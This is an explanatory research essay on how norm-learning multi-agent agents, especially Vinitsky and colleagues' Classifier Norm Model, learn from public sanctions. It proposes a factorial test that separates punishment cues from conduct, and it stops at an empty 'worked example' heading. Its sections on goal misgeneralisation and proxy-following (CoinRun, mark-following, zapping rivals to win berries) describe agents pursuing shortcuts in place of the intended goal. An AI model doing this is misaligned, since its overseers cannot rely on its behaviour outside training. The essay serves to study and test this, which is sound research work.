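# Separating Sanctions from Conduct to Test What Norm-Learning Agents Respond To

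## Norms, sanctions and the question of what an agent has learned

Norm-learning agents are computer programs that learn a group's rules of behaviour from experience, mainly by observing which acts other members punish. They are of practical interest because much of what human groups expect of their members is unwritten. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) argues that artificial agents will therefore often have to learn the rules, and how they work in practice, for themselves.

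An agent that learns from punishment can behave correctly for a long time without having learned which acts the group forbids, because a forbidden act, its punishment and the punisher tend to occur together. The agent may have learned only to react to the signs of punishment, or to be careful around one particular punisher. To find out what it has learned, a researcher can decouple punishment from the conduct it normally accompanies, so that the two conflict, and observe which one the agent follows.

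### Agents, norms and sanctions

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent currently observes. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, write the policy as π(a|o), the probability of action a given observation o. Their agents adjust it to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away weighted by γ^t, so distant rewards matter less when γ is below 1. This set-up does not require the agent to represent rules separately. If an agent stops eating red berries, its policy now gives that action a low probability in the situations it has met, but the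 low probability alone does not show which feature of those situations caused the change.

A multi-agent environment is a world, usually simulated, in which several agents act at once and each one's results depend partly on what the others do. Köster and colleagues' environment is a grid where agents gather berries, see only part of their surroundings, and can fire a "punishing beam" at one another.

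Here, a norm is a group's division of behaviour into approved and disapproved, which the group maintains through sanctions. A sanction is an act by which one agent punishes or shows disapproval of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and physical violence as sanctions. A public sanction is one that every agent can observe and learn from, including those not involved.

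The same encyclopedia entry points out that a norm, once a person has adopted it, both guides that person's own behaviour and serves as a standard for judging others. Compliance means avoiding disapproved behaviour oneself, and enforcement means sanctioning others. An agent can do one without the other. For example, someone who habitually jumps queues may still object when others do it. Köster and colleagues deliberately require little for compliance. An agent complies if it avoids what the group treats as punishable, even if it doesn't understand what a rule is.

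The idea of a norm as a way of sorting behaviour owes much to Hadfield and Weingast (2012), who asked in *What is Law?* how a group could keep order without police or courts. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, and only a boycott by both will deter the seller from cheating. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating and can't observe the other's, so they can act together only if something supplies a shared, public classification of the seller's acts as wrongful or not. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell explain why this account starts from classification and treats norms as a result. The word "norm" already includes both the sorting of behaviour and the expected consequences of a violation, and the account is meant to explain how the two come to be joined. They add that the classification can be entirely implicit.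 An outsider, such as a norm-learning agent, can then discover it only by observing which acts people choose freely without being punished, and which tempting acts they avoid or are punished for.

An outside observer can mistake uniform behaviour for a norm, because much of it has other causes. The animals in a dry landscape may all drink at one water hole because it is the only one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes a version of this example from work on animal behaviour by Westra and colleagues, along with the criterion that a regularity is normative only if individuals stick to it because of how others react to conformity and non-conformity. Drinking at the water hole does not meet this criterion, since an animal that found a second pool could drink there without the others reacting.

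An agent that copies the majority will pick up both norms and mere habits. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found this in language-model agents, which reproduced their companions' unpunished quirks along with the one rule the group enforced. The content of an act does not always show whether it is forbidden, either. Many norms are what this literature calls "silly rules", such as a taboo on a harmless berry, where the forbidden act hurts nobody and looks much like the permitted ones. A learner needs sanctions to pick up such rules because they carry nearly all the information, and for the same reason it might learn to respond to the sanctions themselves.

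### Three things an agent may have learned

Suppose a woman moves to a city where drivers disapprove of cutting into an exit queue at the last moment. They honk at people who do it, and Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use honking as their everyday example of a sanction in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. On her morning commute somebody always tries to cut in, and drivers honk at the exit most days. The most reliable honker is a man in a grey van who drives to work at the same hour. She tries cutting in a few times, gets honked at, and after some weeks waits in the queue like everybody else.

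On the conduct hypothesis, she has learned to sort manoeuvres into acceptable and unacceptable, and she counts cutting in as unacceptable. She would wait her turn even when nobody honked, and she would keep merging normally elsewhere even if an irritable driver honked at her for it.

Under the cue hypothesis, the driver has learned only that horns mean trouble, so she stays in her lane when she hears them. If no one honked, she would cut in, and if someone honked during a proper merge, she would abandon it.

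She may instead have learned to respond to the man in the van. Under this sanctioner hypothesis, she queues when she can see him in her mirror and does as she likes on Sundays, when he is at home.

Her record over those weeks fits all three hypotheses, because the queue-jumping, the horns and the van occurred together. More mornings of the same kind, however many, would not distinguish between the hypotheses. They make different predictions only on unusual mornings, when the horns are silent, a honk is misplaced or the van is missing.

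The same uncertainty applies to her enforcement. Once she starts honking at others, she may be honking at those who cut in, or at whoever is already being honked at, or only when the van is there to join in. What prompts her to honk may differ from what guides her own compliance. She could recognise cutting in well enough to avoid it, yet honk at other drivers only because someone else already is. Her policy could also give some weight to each of the three.

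The Sunday lapse is ambiguous, because a driver who does not know the norm and a driver who has no motive to follow it can behave the same way. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses a related contrast for legal rules, between agents that comply because of the threat of sanctions and agents that take an "internal point of view" toward the law and would comply without any sanctions. A driver of the first kind may know exactly which manoeuvre the city condemns and still cut in on Sunday because nobody is around to object. Her lapse looks like evidence for the sanctioner hypothesis, even though she has learned the category. Seeing how she drives near a stranger's car would help to distinguish the cases. If she behaves in front of any driver who might honk, she is tracking the risk of punishment in general, which requires knowing what draws it. If she behaves only in front of the grey van,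 the narrower explanation becomes more likely. Experiments that remove sanctions need the same caution. Continued compliance does not show that sanctions never mattered, because, as Anagnou and Salge note, norms that people have internalised can outlast the enforcement that established them.

### Marks and acts

A sanction such as a honk can be over in a second, but simulations often use signals that last longer. The signals also vary between experiments, so "the agent responds to the sanction signal" can describe quite different findings.

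In the berry world of Köster and colleagues, when an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents immediately see it change colour. The environment applies this violation mark before anyone has punished the rule-breaker. When one agent fires its beam at another, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target carries the mark, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. An agent can therefore become an excellent enforcer by shooting marked players, without knowing anything about berries. It would be odd to call that a failure, since the scheme rewards shooting marked players. The mark cannot explain compliance in the same direct way, though, because the agent that carries it cannot see it.

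Vinitsky and colleagues use a sanction mark, a visible trace that a punishment leaves on its target. When one agent zaps another, the target freezes for 25 time steps and carries a mark, which fades if no further zap arrives within 50 steps. A second zap during that time removes the target from play for 25 steps and takes away 10 points. The mark is reliable evidence that the agent was zapped, but not that it deserved to be. Agents also take on the colour of the berry they last planted. This colour is a trace of conduct, not a violation mark or a sanction mark, and the group may or may not disapprove of the conduct it reveals. Vinitsky and colleagues compare it to chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie.

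The act of sanctioning is the zap itself, an event with a sender, a target and a moment in time. It is the only one of these signals that always involves a sanctioner, so the sanctioner hypothesis applies most directly to it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment for testing language models that has no individual sanctioner. The program holds a fixed hidden norm, and when an agent breaks it, the program deducts a penalty and at the same time marks the offender with a red X for one time step. An agent in that environment might learn to respond to the conduct or to the X, but it cannot learn to fear a particular punisher.

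### Whether a sanction can be false

Decoupling presupposes that a sanction can fail to match the conduct it is applied to. It is unclear how this could happen if a norm is whatever the group sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues write that their agents' actions "do not have any objective normative status" and that an act counts as a transgression only if the group has sanctioned similar acts in the past. On that view, zapping an agent for planting red berries is not a mistake, because the zap itself contributes slightly to making it wrong to plant them.

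Some experiments avoid the objection by design. Köster and colleagues and Li and colleagues write the norm into the program, so punishing an innocent agent is a mistake by a standard independent of any punishment. The objection still needs an answer for real groups with unwritten rules and for the agents of Vinitsky and colleagues, whose norms emerge from their own sanctioning, because neither has a written norm to check punishments against.

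Separating sanctions from conduct requires distinguishing a single sanction from the group's overall pattern of sanctions. The status of conduct depends on the pattern, and any one sanction can depart from it. Drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to rebuke, and a driver who is being warned may feel rebuked anyway, but Vinitsky and colleagues observe that the overall pattern of honking shapes driving in the city. Their agents sometimes zap a rival just to get at its berries. Formal institutions also make mistakes, and *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* refers to their "costly and error-prone procedures". According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew a similar distinction between the way laws function and a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer calls. In an ordinary game, the scorer can make a wrong call, even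 if the ruling stands.

To make the distinction more exact, suppose a kind of conduct has occurred n times where others could have punished it, and they did so k times. Vinitsky and colleagues count each occasion on which an agent could have punished and did not as an approval. The conduct counts as disapproved if k/n is at least one half, and as approved otherwise. A false sanction is then a punishment of approved conduct, and a missing sanction is a failure to punish disapproved conduct. If drivers have merged properly 1,000 times and drawn 20 honks, the rate is 2 per cent, and one more honk hardly changes it. Reaching one half would take n − 2k further occasions, all of them punished, or 960 in this case. The cut-off of one half is chosen for convenience, and a real group's threshold may be vaguer, but the reply does not depend on the exact figure.

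This depends on n being large. If people have seen a manoeuvre only twice, without a honk either time, two honks are enough to reach the threshold. With so few observations, there is hardly a pattern for a sanction to depart from, so no one knows enough to call the sanction false.

The reply fails completely when the pattern itself changes. *SCENE* (2026), which tests chatbots on the unwritten rules of group chats, starts from the observation that these rules evolve as groups change. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that one individual acting alone can disrupt a convention but not establish a new one, whereas once a large enough fraction of the group switches, precedent leads the rest to follow. So the first drivers to honk at ordinary merging are mistaken, but if enough of them persist they become right, though no particular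 honk marks the change. Agents that punish whatever they have seen others punish can speed up this process, because false sanctions can lead them to sanction the same conduct sincerely. One example is the Classifier Norm Model of Vinitsky and colleagues, which receives an internal reward for sanctioning in line with its prediction of the group's disapproval.

This affects how a researcher may intervene. If a misplaced honk is played to one trained driver in a test from which no driver learns, the city's pattern of honking doesn't change and the honk is still false. Adding false honks to the record from which all the drivers learn is riskier, because enough of them may create a new norm. A driver who then comes to disapprove of ordinary merging may have learned that norm correctly, but an experimenter who still scores her against the old one will mark her wrong.

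## How an agent learns a norm by classifying public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues introduced the Classifier Norm Model (CNM) in 2021 and published a journal version in 2023. The model rewards an agent for punishing what it predicts its group will punish. Each agent has two neural networks, a classifier and a policy. The classifier takes an image of the agent's surroundings and outputs the probability that a punishment will follow. It learns from everyone's punishments, while the policy learns from the agent's own rewards, so the two can learn different things from the same events.

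### The record of sanctions

Each entry in the record describes a sanctioning opportunity, a moment when one agent could punish another. Agents punish with a zapping beam that reaches three grid cells, so an opportunity arises whenever another agent is in range and the beam has recharged. Vinitsky and colleagues write each entry as (i, j, c, z). Agent i has the opportunity, agent j is the possible target, and c is the context, meaning what i has observed. The label z is 1 if i zaps j with its next action and 0 otherwise. Every agent receives every entry, including those about encounters on the far side of the map.

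Suppose agent 4 walks past agent 7 without zapping it and later zaps agent 9. The record gains an entry with z = 0 for agent 7 and one with z = 1 for agent 9. Because the record has no label for indifference, the zero counts as approval of agent 7, although agent 4 may just have been busy, since an agent can't zap and move in the same step. Vinitsky and colleagues note that one could instead treat a reward as approval and its absence as disapproval. They use punishment partly because it often requires fewer resources from a society, which would have to supply the rewards.

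The context could include everything agent i has seen and done, but in the experiments it is a single image, because an agent's colour already shows its recent work. The image is 88 pixels square and covers 11 by 11 grid cells centred on agent i. It does not mark which agent is the target. If agents 7 and 9 stand side by side and agent 4 zaps only agent 9, the two entries have the same context but opposite labels. The classifier can therefore learn whether a scene tends to lead to a zap, but only indirectly whether a particular agent in the scene has done something wrong.

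### Predicting the next punishment

The classifier, written Ψ, assigns each context a probability Ψ(c) that a zap will follow. Training adjusts it to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which averages a penalty for poor predictions over the M opportunities in the data:

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

Only one of the two terms counts for any given entry. If the classifier gives a scene a probability of 0.9 and a zap follows, the entry adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum. If no zap follows, it adds −log 0.1, or about 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the sum. When the same kind of scene recurs many times and a zap follows only sometimes, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the share of occasions on which a zap followed. This share is the ratio k/n from the previous section. However, the actual training procedure gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight,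 so the prediction for a scene can pass 0.5 merely because agents zap in it more often than usual.

The record includes the punisher's identity, but the loss does not, and it weights every agent's zaps equally. The classifier therefore can't learn that one punisher matters more unless something in the image identifies that punisher. The policy is less restricted because it learns from what was in view when the agent itself was zapped, but agents that do the same work look alike, so individuals are hard to tell apart.

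### From prediction to behaviour

The agent turns the probability into a yes-or-no signal, p, which is 1 if Ψ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The pseudoreward Ω, a reward added inside the agent, depends on whether the agent's zaps agree with this signal:

- Ω = +α if the agent zaps and Ψ ≥ 0.5
- Ω = −β if the agent zaps and Ψ < 0.5
- Ω = 0 if the agent does not zap

An agent that does not sanction a disapproved act forgoes α but receives no penalty. The policy learns to maximise the discounted sum of ordinary rewards and pseudorewards, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

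The policy also receives p directly as an input. The classifier processes the image from one step earlier, and the network adds the result to its own analysis of the current image, just before a component that carries memory from step to step. The design prevents policy training from altering the classifier through this connection. Otherwise, an agent might increase its reward by making the classifier predict zaps wherever zapping benefited the agent.

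With p available, the policy can learn to enforce simply by zapping when p is 1. Each such zap earns α, and the policy doesn't have to learn anything about berries. The agent's enforcement is then exactly as good as its classifier. But the policy also receives the image, so it could learn to rely on some feature of it and give p little weight.

The pseudoreward does not depend on what the agent itself plants or eats, so it does not directly teach compliance. A CNM agent learns to avoid disapproved work through ordinary reinforcement learning, because others zap it for such work and it loses time and sometimes points. An agent could therefore use an accurate classifier to enforce a norm while its own compliance depended on whether anyone was near enough to zap it.

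Early in training, agents zap more or less at random. If by chance they zap blue planters slightly more often than others, their classifiers learn the difference, and every agent starts to earn pseudoreward for zapping blue planters. The extra zaps give the classifiers clearer examples, and agents are punished more for planting blue. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this a "runaway bandwagon effect", in which most agents end up supporting one norm. The designers do not choose the norm in advance, and a different chance pattern of early zaps could have produced a norm against red.

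### The two games

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the CNM in two games that reward a group for settling on one way of working. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a map with 384 berry sites in three colours. Eight agents prefer red berries and eight prefer green. An agent earns 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 point for any other berry. It can replant a berry in another colour by firing a planting beam at it.

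At each step, every site produces a berry with probability 0.0000025 × c, where c is the number of sites of that colour. If the three colours have 128 sites each, the whole map yields about 0.12 berries per step. If all 384 sites have one colour, it yields about 0.37. Even the agents that prefer green gain from an all-red map, because tripling the number of berries outweighs the drop from an average of 1.33 points per berry on an evenly mixed map to 1 point.

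The group still has trouble reaching a single colour. Its members disagree about which colour it should be, and a few planters cannot change the whole map's colour by themselves (the start-up problem). Planting also takes time and earns nothing, so each agent does best by eating while the others plant (the free-rider problem).

The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, poses the same difficulties, but the work is cleaning up pollution. Agents eat apples worth 1 point each, and how the apples grow depends on two types of pollution. No apples grow if the agents clean both types equally, so the group has to concentrate on one, and some agents have to clean instead of eating.

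An agent's colour shows which pollution it last cleaned in the cleaning game, and which berry it last planted in Allelopathic Harvest. In both games, grey usually indicates a free-rider. Agents start Allelopathic Harvest grey and may turn grey again when they eat. In the cleaning game, an agent turns grey after eating 21 apples in a row without cleaning.

The pseudorewards are smaller in the berry game (α = 0.2, β = 0.4) than in the cleaning game (α = 1, β = 2). The penalty for a zap against the classifier's prediction is less than the reward for one berry in the berry game, and equal to the reward for two apples in the cleaning game.

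### Results

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game with 20 random seeds and the cleaning game with 10. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so comparing runs with different seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance. The comparison agents used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, A3C, without the influence of a classifier.

The designers measured the classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on zaps and its accuracy on non-zaps. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most opportunities pass without a zap, so a classifier that always predicted "no zap" would usually be right, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. In trial runs, balanced accuracy rose above 0.9, and the designers used that point to decide when to stop training the classifier. Stopping the training turned out to be necessary for lasting gains. Balanced accuracy stayed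 fairly high afterwards.

This accuracy partly results from the pseudoreward. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that agents quickly adjust their zapping to match the classifier, which makes its predictions come true. High accuracy also does not show what the predictions are based on. If every agent zapped whoever already carried a sanction mark, a classifier that relied on the mark would be just as accurate as one that recognised forbidden planting.

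The main measure of coordination in the berry game is the monoculture fraction, the share of sites with the most common colour. It can't fall below one third. With the CNM, its average in the second half of an episode rose above one half. If one colour has half the sites and the other two have a quarter each, the map yields only about 12 per cent more berries than an even split. The large gains come from runs that get close to a single colour.

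Vinitsky and colleagues plotted the shares of the three colours as a point in a triangle, with a pure monoculture at each corner. A point near the centre means the agents are free-riding or undoing one another's planting. CNM groups moved away from the centre towards the corners. Most of this movement happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, a few runs shifted slightly and one fell back into full free-riding.

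Collective return, the total reward of all the agents excluding pseudorewards, was higher with the CNM in both games. In the cleaning game, the groups also managed to concentrate on one type of pollution. An agent can lose 10 points when zapped, but the total number of zaps stayed the same or increased, so the CNM did not raise returns by reducing zapping. The agents earned enough extra fruit to more than make up for the points lost through punishment.

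To see whom the groups punished, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated the probability of being zapped given an agent's colour. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(zapped | colour) = p(colour | zapped) × p(zapped) / p(colour)

For example, if grey agents make up 10 per cent of the population but 30 per cent of those zapped, their risk is three times the average. In the berry game, grey agents had a clearly higher risk than agents of the dominant colour early in training. In the cleaning game, the difference was noisier and appeared only later. The gap in risk between the second most common colour and the dominant colour was even larger. An agent that switched from the dominant colour to the second most common one could therefore expect more zaps, which helps to explain why the groups kept the same dominant colour.

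These figures show that punishment followed colour, but the calculation uses colour as a proxy for conduct, so they cannot separate the two. The comparison between grey and dominant agents is also harder to interpret because an agent often turns grey as a result of having just eaten. It is then probably standing among berries, where a hungry rival has another reason to zap it. This problem affects the comparison between two planting colours less.

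All the results come from groups that trained together, with each agent controlling one player in every episode. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter test, in which trained agents join groups made up mostly of strangers and have to act on the strangers' norms without retraining. High returns among familiar partners do not show that a CNM agent could do this.

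### What a single frame contains

A frame contains at least three things other than the forbidden act that could predict a zap: the colour of the possible target, a sanction mark left by an earlier zap, and nearby berries or apples.

The target's colour is the cue most closely tied to conduct. In a group that zaps blue planters, a zap is more likely when a blue agent is in the frame, so the classifier can predict zaps from colour without representing planting. Relying on colour usually works, because agents turn blue by planting blue. However, an agent acquires a colour only when it changes a berry. On a map that is almost entirely red, a willing red planter finds little to replant, and after a few meals it could look the same as a free-rider.

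Vinitsky and colleagues ran into this problem while building the berry game. Punishers responded to greyness, and agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. The designers removed this behaviour by changing the rule so that an agent that eats a berry turns grey with probability 1 − m, where m is the monoculture fraction. At 90 per cent monoculture, only about one berry in ten turns the agent that eats it grey. They describe the episode in an appendix and give no measurements, but it is an accidental case in which an agent's colour did not match its conduct.

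The classifier could also base its prediction on the sanction mark. It receives the image from before the zap it is trying to predict, so that zap's mark cannot be in the frame, but a mark from an earlier zap can be. A marked agent is frozen at first, so a punisher that stays nearby has several more chances to zap it before it can escape, and a second zap would remove a rival from play. If agents often take these chances, a mark predicts another zap, and other agents receive pseudoreward for joining in against anyone who has just been zapped. But if agents tend to ignore a frozen rival because it is no longer competing with them, the classifier learns to treat the mark as a sign that no zap will follow. In both cases, its prediction depends on how the group has already reacted to the target.

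Nearby fruit predicts zaps because agents fight over it. A frame with a ripe berry between two agents may precede a zap more often than a frame with bare ground between them, whatever colour the agents are. The classifier has no separate input for the target's behaviour, so a berry in the image predicts a zap as well as a blue agent does if both appear before zaps equally often.

Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifier starts with something simple of this kind, because its accuracy on single frames is high. They suggest that the early behaviour might be "zap when competing over berries" or "zap agents of a particular color". They also acknowledge that the classifier needs an "identifiable visual cue that correlates with the behavior to be made normative", and they propose to remedy this by training it on short video clips of what happened before each sanction. A clip could show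 the planting itself, which a single frame usually can't. It could also show another agent zapping the same target a moment earlier, which the classifier could use as a new shortcut.

### Zaps to win berries

The record doesn't show whether a zap was punishment or robbery, because z is 1 whenever one agent zaps another. Agents have an incentive to zap for gain, since they can take the fruit around a rival while it is frozen.

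The pseudoreward discourages competitive zaps only if β is large enough. In the berry game, an agent that zaps against its classifier's prediction loses 0.4, and a single extra berry, worth 1 or 2, more than makes up for it. In the cleaning game, the agent would need more than two extra apples to make up for the penalty. Vinitsky and colleagues tested a smaller penalty there by setting both α and β to 0.9, just below the value of one apple. Collective return fell slightly but remained above that of agents without the classifier. The norm was therefore still beneficial in that game when competitive zaps were penalized less, although the test also changed the reward for approved zaps.

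A competitive zap also affects what the classifier learns. In an invented example, a group plants red and does not object to red planters. Its agents have 1,000 opportunities to zap a red agent. In 100 of these, a ripe berry is within reach of both agents, and the agents zap 60 times to get it. In the other 900, they zap 9 times, by accident or while exploring. Overall, they zap red agents in 6.9 per cent of opportunities, which seems like clear approval of red planting.

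A classifier that used only the target's colour would predict 0.069 every time, with an average loss of about 0.25. One that also used the berry would predict 0.6 when a berry was in reach and 0.01 otherwise, with a loss of about 0.12, so training favours it. Its output passes 0.5 whenever two agents meet at a ripe berry, so an agent that began zapping there to get food now also earns α, the reward for enforcing the norm, when its target is a red planter.

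By the k/n rule, the group does have a norm against crowding another agent at a berry, since agents who do this are zapped more than half the time. But a norm about crowding should distinguish the agent that arrived first from the one that pushed in. An agent that zaps whoever is near the food doesn't make this distinction, and the newcomer may be the one that fires. Even if the group followed a rule that did, the classifier could not learn it, because a single frame would not show who arrived first.

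Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the classifier could also end up labelling all behaviour as approved or all of it as disapproved, because the training loss does not require it to use both labels. An agent whose classifier always predicted a zap would receive α for any zap, including one aimed at a well-behaved neighbour with a berry.

### Related agents since the CNM

No agent published in 2025 or 2026 appears to keep both the classifier trained on public sanctions and the pseudoreward for acting on its predictions. Researchers have approached the problem in other ways, often by moving the classification outside the agent.

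*Altared Environments* (Trivedi et al., 2024) does this most directly, in a variant of the berry game where the environment rewards correct punishment. An "altar" in the centre of the map displays the approved berry colour. An agent gains a net 10 points for zapping a target of any other colour and loses 10 for zapping one of the approved colour. With these rewards, groups reached more than 95 per cent monoculture whether or not the altar was visible. Agents that could see the altar earned more and kept punishing free-riders, while those that couldn't gradually stopped punishing. Because the rewards depend on the target's colour, an agent that enforces well in this game may know only colours, much as a CNM agent may.

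Language-model agents have mostly received their norms in words. In *Normative Modules* (2024), named chieftains declare which fruit the group should harvest, and agents criticise one another for following or ignoring a declaration. An agent with a normative module learns from the criticism which chieftain the group follows. The agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) share a renewable resource, choose whom to punish, and propose and vote on a norm in each round. The vote makes the norm explicit, so they do not have to infer it from punishments alone.

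Two theoretical works are closer to the ideas behind the CNM. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) cites the CNM and explains norms as correlated equilibria, in which each player follows a shared signal because it would gain nothing by deviating. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction as information for everyone who sees or hears of it, unlike the numerical rewards of reinforcement learning. It calls an agent sensitive to a sanction if remembering that the sanction followed a similar act makes the agent less likely to act that way in the same context. A CNM agent only partly fits this description. News of a distant zap changes its classifier, and therefore what it punishes, but its own planting changes mainly after others zap it.

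NormGym, the environment of Li and colleagues, has 50 norms in four families, and two of the families show how much the CNM depends on violations leaving a visible trace. The 12 access norms restrict which locations an agent may enter, and a single image could often show a violation. The 11 procedure norms restrict how or when an agent may act, and whether an act is permissible can depend on the time or on what the agent did earlier. A classifier given a single frame could learn such a norm only if the designers made the agent's history visible, as Vinitsky and colleagues did with colour.

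## Designing a test in which sanctions and conduct disagree

An agent's record in training usually can't show whether it responds to conduct or to the signs of punishment. Suppose that in 98 per cent of encounters in the berry game, agents with a sanction mark have recently planted a forbidden colour and agents without one have not. An agent that zaps whoever has a mark and ignores planting then makes the right choice 98 per cent of the time. An agent that has learned the norm perfectly does only two percentage points better, and ordinary errors in aiming can hide that gap. Balanced accuracy doesn't help, because the mark-follower also scores 98 per cent on it if mark and conduct agree equally often among violators and non-violators.

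Training may not remove this shortcut, because an agent loses little reward by taking it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could pursue either the true goal or a proxy, a different goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. They proved that if the two goals conflict in a share α of training situations, and the total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore produce a proxy-follower whenever α is no larger than ε. If the goals conflict in 2 per cent of situations, for example, an average within 0.02 of the best does not rule out mark-following. The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent, and whether it does also depends on what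 the agent's network learns most easily.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when such an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their games, CoinRun, an agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The problem had not shown up in its training score because running to the end and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward.

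### Cue conflicts in vision research

Image-recognition researchers had already met this problem. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether neural networks identify objects by shape or by surface texture. The two normally occur together, as a cat's shape does with its fur, so the researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either cue, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

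Geirhos and colleagues had first tried removing texture by showing silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did badly, possibly because they had never seen such pictures, so the conflict images kept the look of natural photographs. They also used only source pictures that all four networks could recognise. A test of sanctions needs a similar check, because an agent that ignores a mark may be unable to see it.

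*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network may follow one cue in a conflict image because that cue is more conspicuous, even if it relies on the other in ordinary images. In the original conflict images, for example, the texture also covered the background. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they disrupted local shape by shuffling small patches of the image.

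*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies a separate weakness in the usual score. The score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80 and 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues also built a new set of images with clearer and better-balanced cues. On these, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images.

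These criticisms are a reason to test sanctions using cases where mark and conduct agree as well as cases where they conflict, and to measure the effects of mark and conduct separately.

### Eight combinations

A factorial test presents every combination of its factors. Here the target's conduct, the mark and the sanctioner each have two possible values, which gives eight combinations. The tester freezes the agent's networks so that the agent does not learn from the trials. A CNM agent's policy also carries memory from step to step, which the tester has to reset before each trial.

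The test could use a population in Allelopathic Harvest that has made red its dominant crop and zaps agents for planting blue. The tester puts another agent, the target, within range of the tested agent's beam. The target has just planted either blue (violating) or red (compliant), with or without a sanction mark on it. A familiar sanctioner, an agent that delivered many of the zaps in training, is either in view or absent. The tester records whether the tested agent zaps the target.

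| Target's conduct | Mark | Sanctioner | Conduct hypothesis | Cue hypothesis | Sanctioner hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating (blue) | Present | Present | Zap | Zap | Zap |
| Violating (blue) | Present | Absent | Zap | Zap | No zap |
| Violating (blue) | Absent | Present | Zap | No zap | Zap |
| Violating (blue) | Absent | Absent | Zap | No zap | No zap |
| Compliant (red) | Present | Present | No zap | Zap | Zap |
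| Compliant (red) | Present | Absent | No zap | Zap | No zap |
| Compliant (red) | Absent | Present | No zap | No zap | Zap |
| Compliant (red) | Absent | Absent | No zap | No zap | No zap |

The table gives each hypothesis in its pure form. For instance, under the sanctioner hypothesis, the agent zaps anyone within range whenever the familiar punisher is near. All three hypotheses agree only in the top and bottom rows, which are the situations an agent meets most often in training if violations, marks and the punisher occur together. Any two hypotheses disagree in four of the eight rows.

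The test needs all eight combinations because real agents may combine the pure forms. For example, an agent might zap violators only when the familiar sanctioner is present. In those trials, it looks as if it has learned which conduct is forbidden. Researchers can identify its actual rule only by comparing them with trials where the sanctioner is absent, in which it never punishes anyone.

No published study appears to have run this three-way test on agents that learn from sanctions. Running it in Allelopathic Harvest would require care with each factor.

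Conduct is hard to vary by itself because an agent that plants blue also turns blue, so an apparent effect of conduct may be an effect of colour. The tester can separate the two by overriding the game's colouring, so that some targets plant blue but stay red and others plant red but appear blue. This adds colour as a fourth factor and doubles the number of combinations to sixteen.

An agent may zap a marked target simply to remove a rival from play, so the tester should clear ripe berries from the area and check whether the agent still zaps. The target should also be moving, so that the tester doesn't confuse a response to the mark with a response to helplessness. Agents have already met marked targets that could move, because the mark outlasts the freeze.

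The sanctioner has to be recognisable. Agents that do the same work look alike, so the designers would have to give one punisher a distinctive appearance before training starts. In trials without it, an ordinary agent should take its place to keep the number of agents in view the same. Hiding the sanctioner is different from disarming it. Anagnou and Salge propose a test for norms in which the researcher removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and checks whether the group's regular behaviour disappears. Disarming the punisher would have little effect in a short trial with a frozen agent, because the agent could not find out that a familiar punisher's beam no longer worked.

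A separate version of the test measures compliance. The tester puts the agent beside a berry it could replant and records how often it plants blue. The conduct hypothesis predicts that the agent will avoid blue in every condition. The cue hypothesis predicts that it will avoid blue mainly when a marked agent is nearby, and the sanctioner hypothesis predicts that it will do so mainly when the familiar punisher is in view.

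### A worked example

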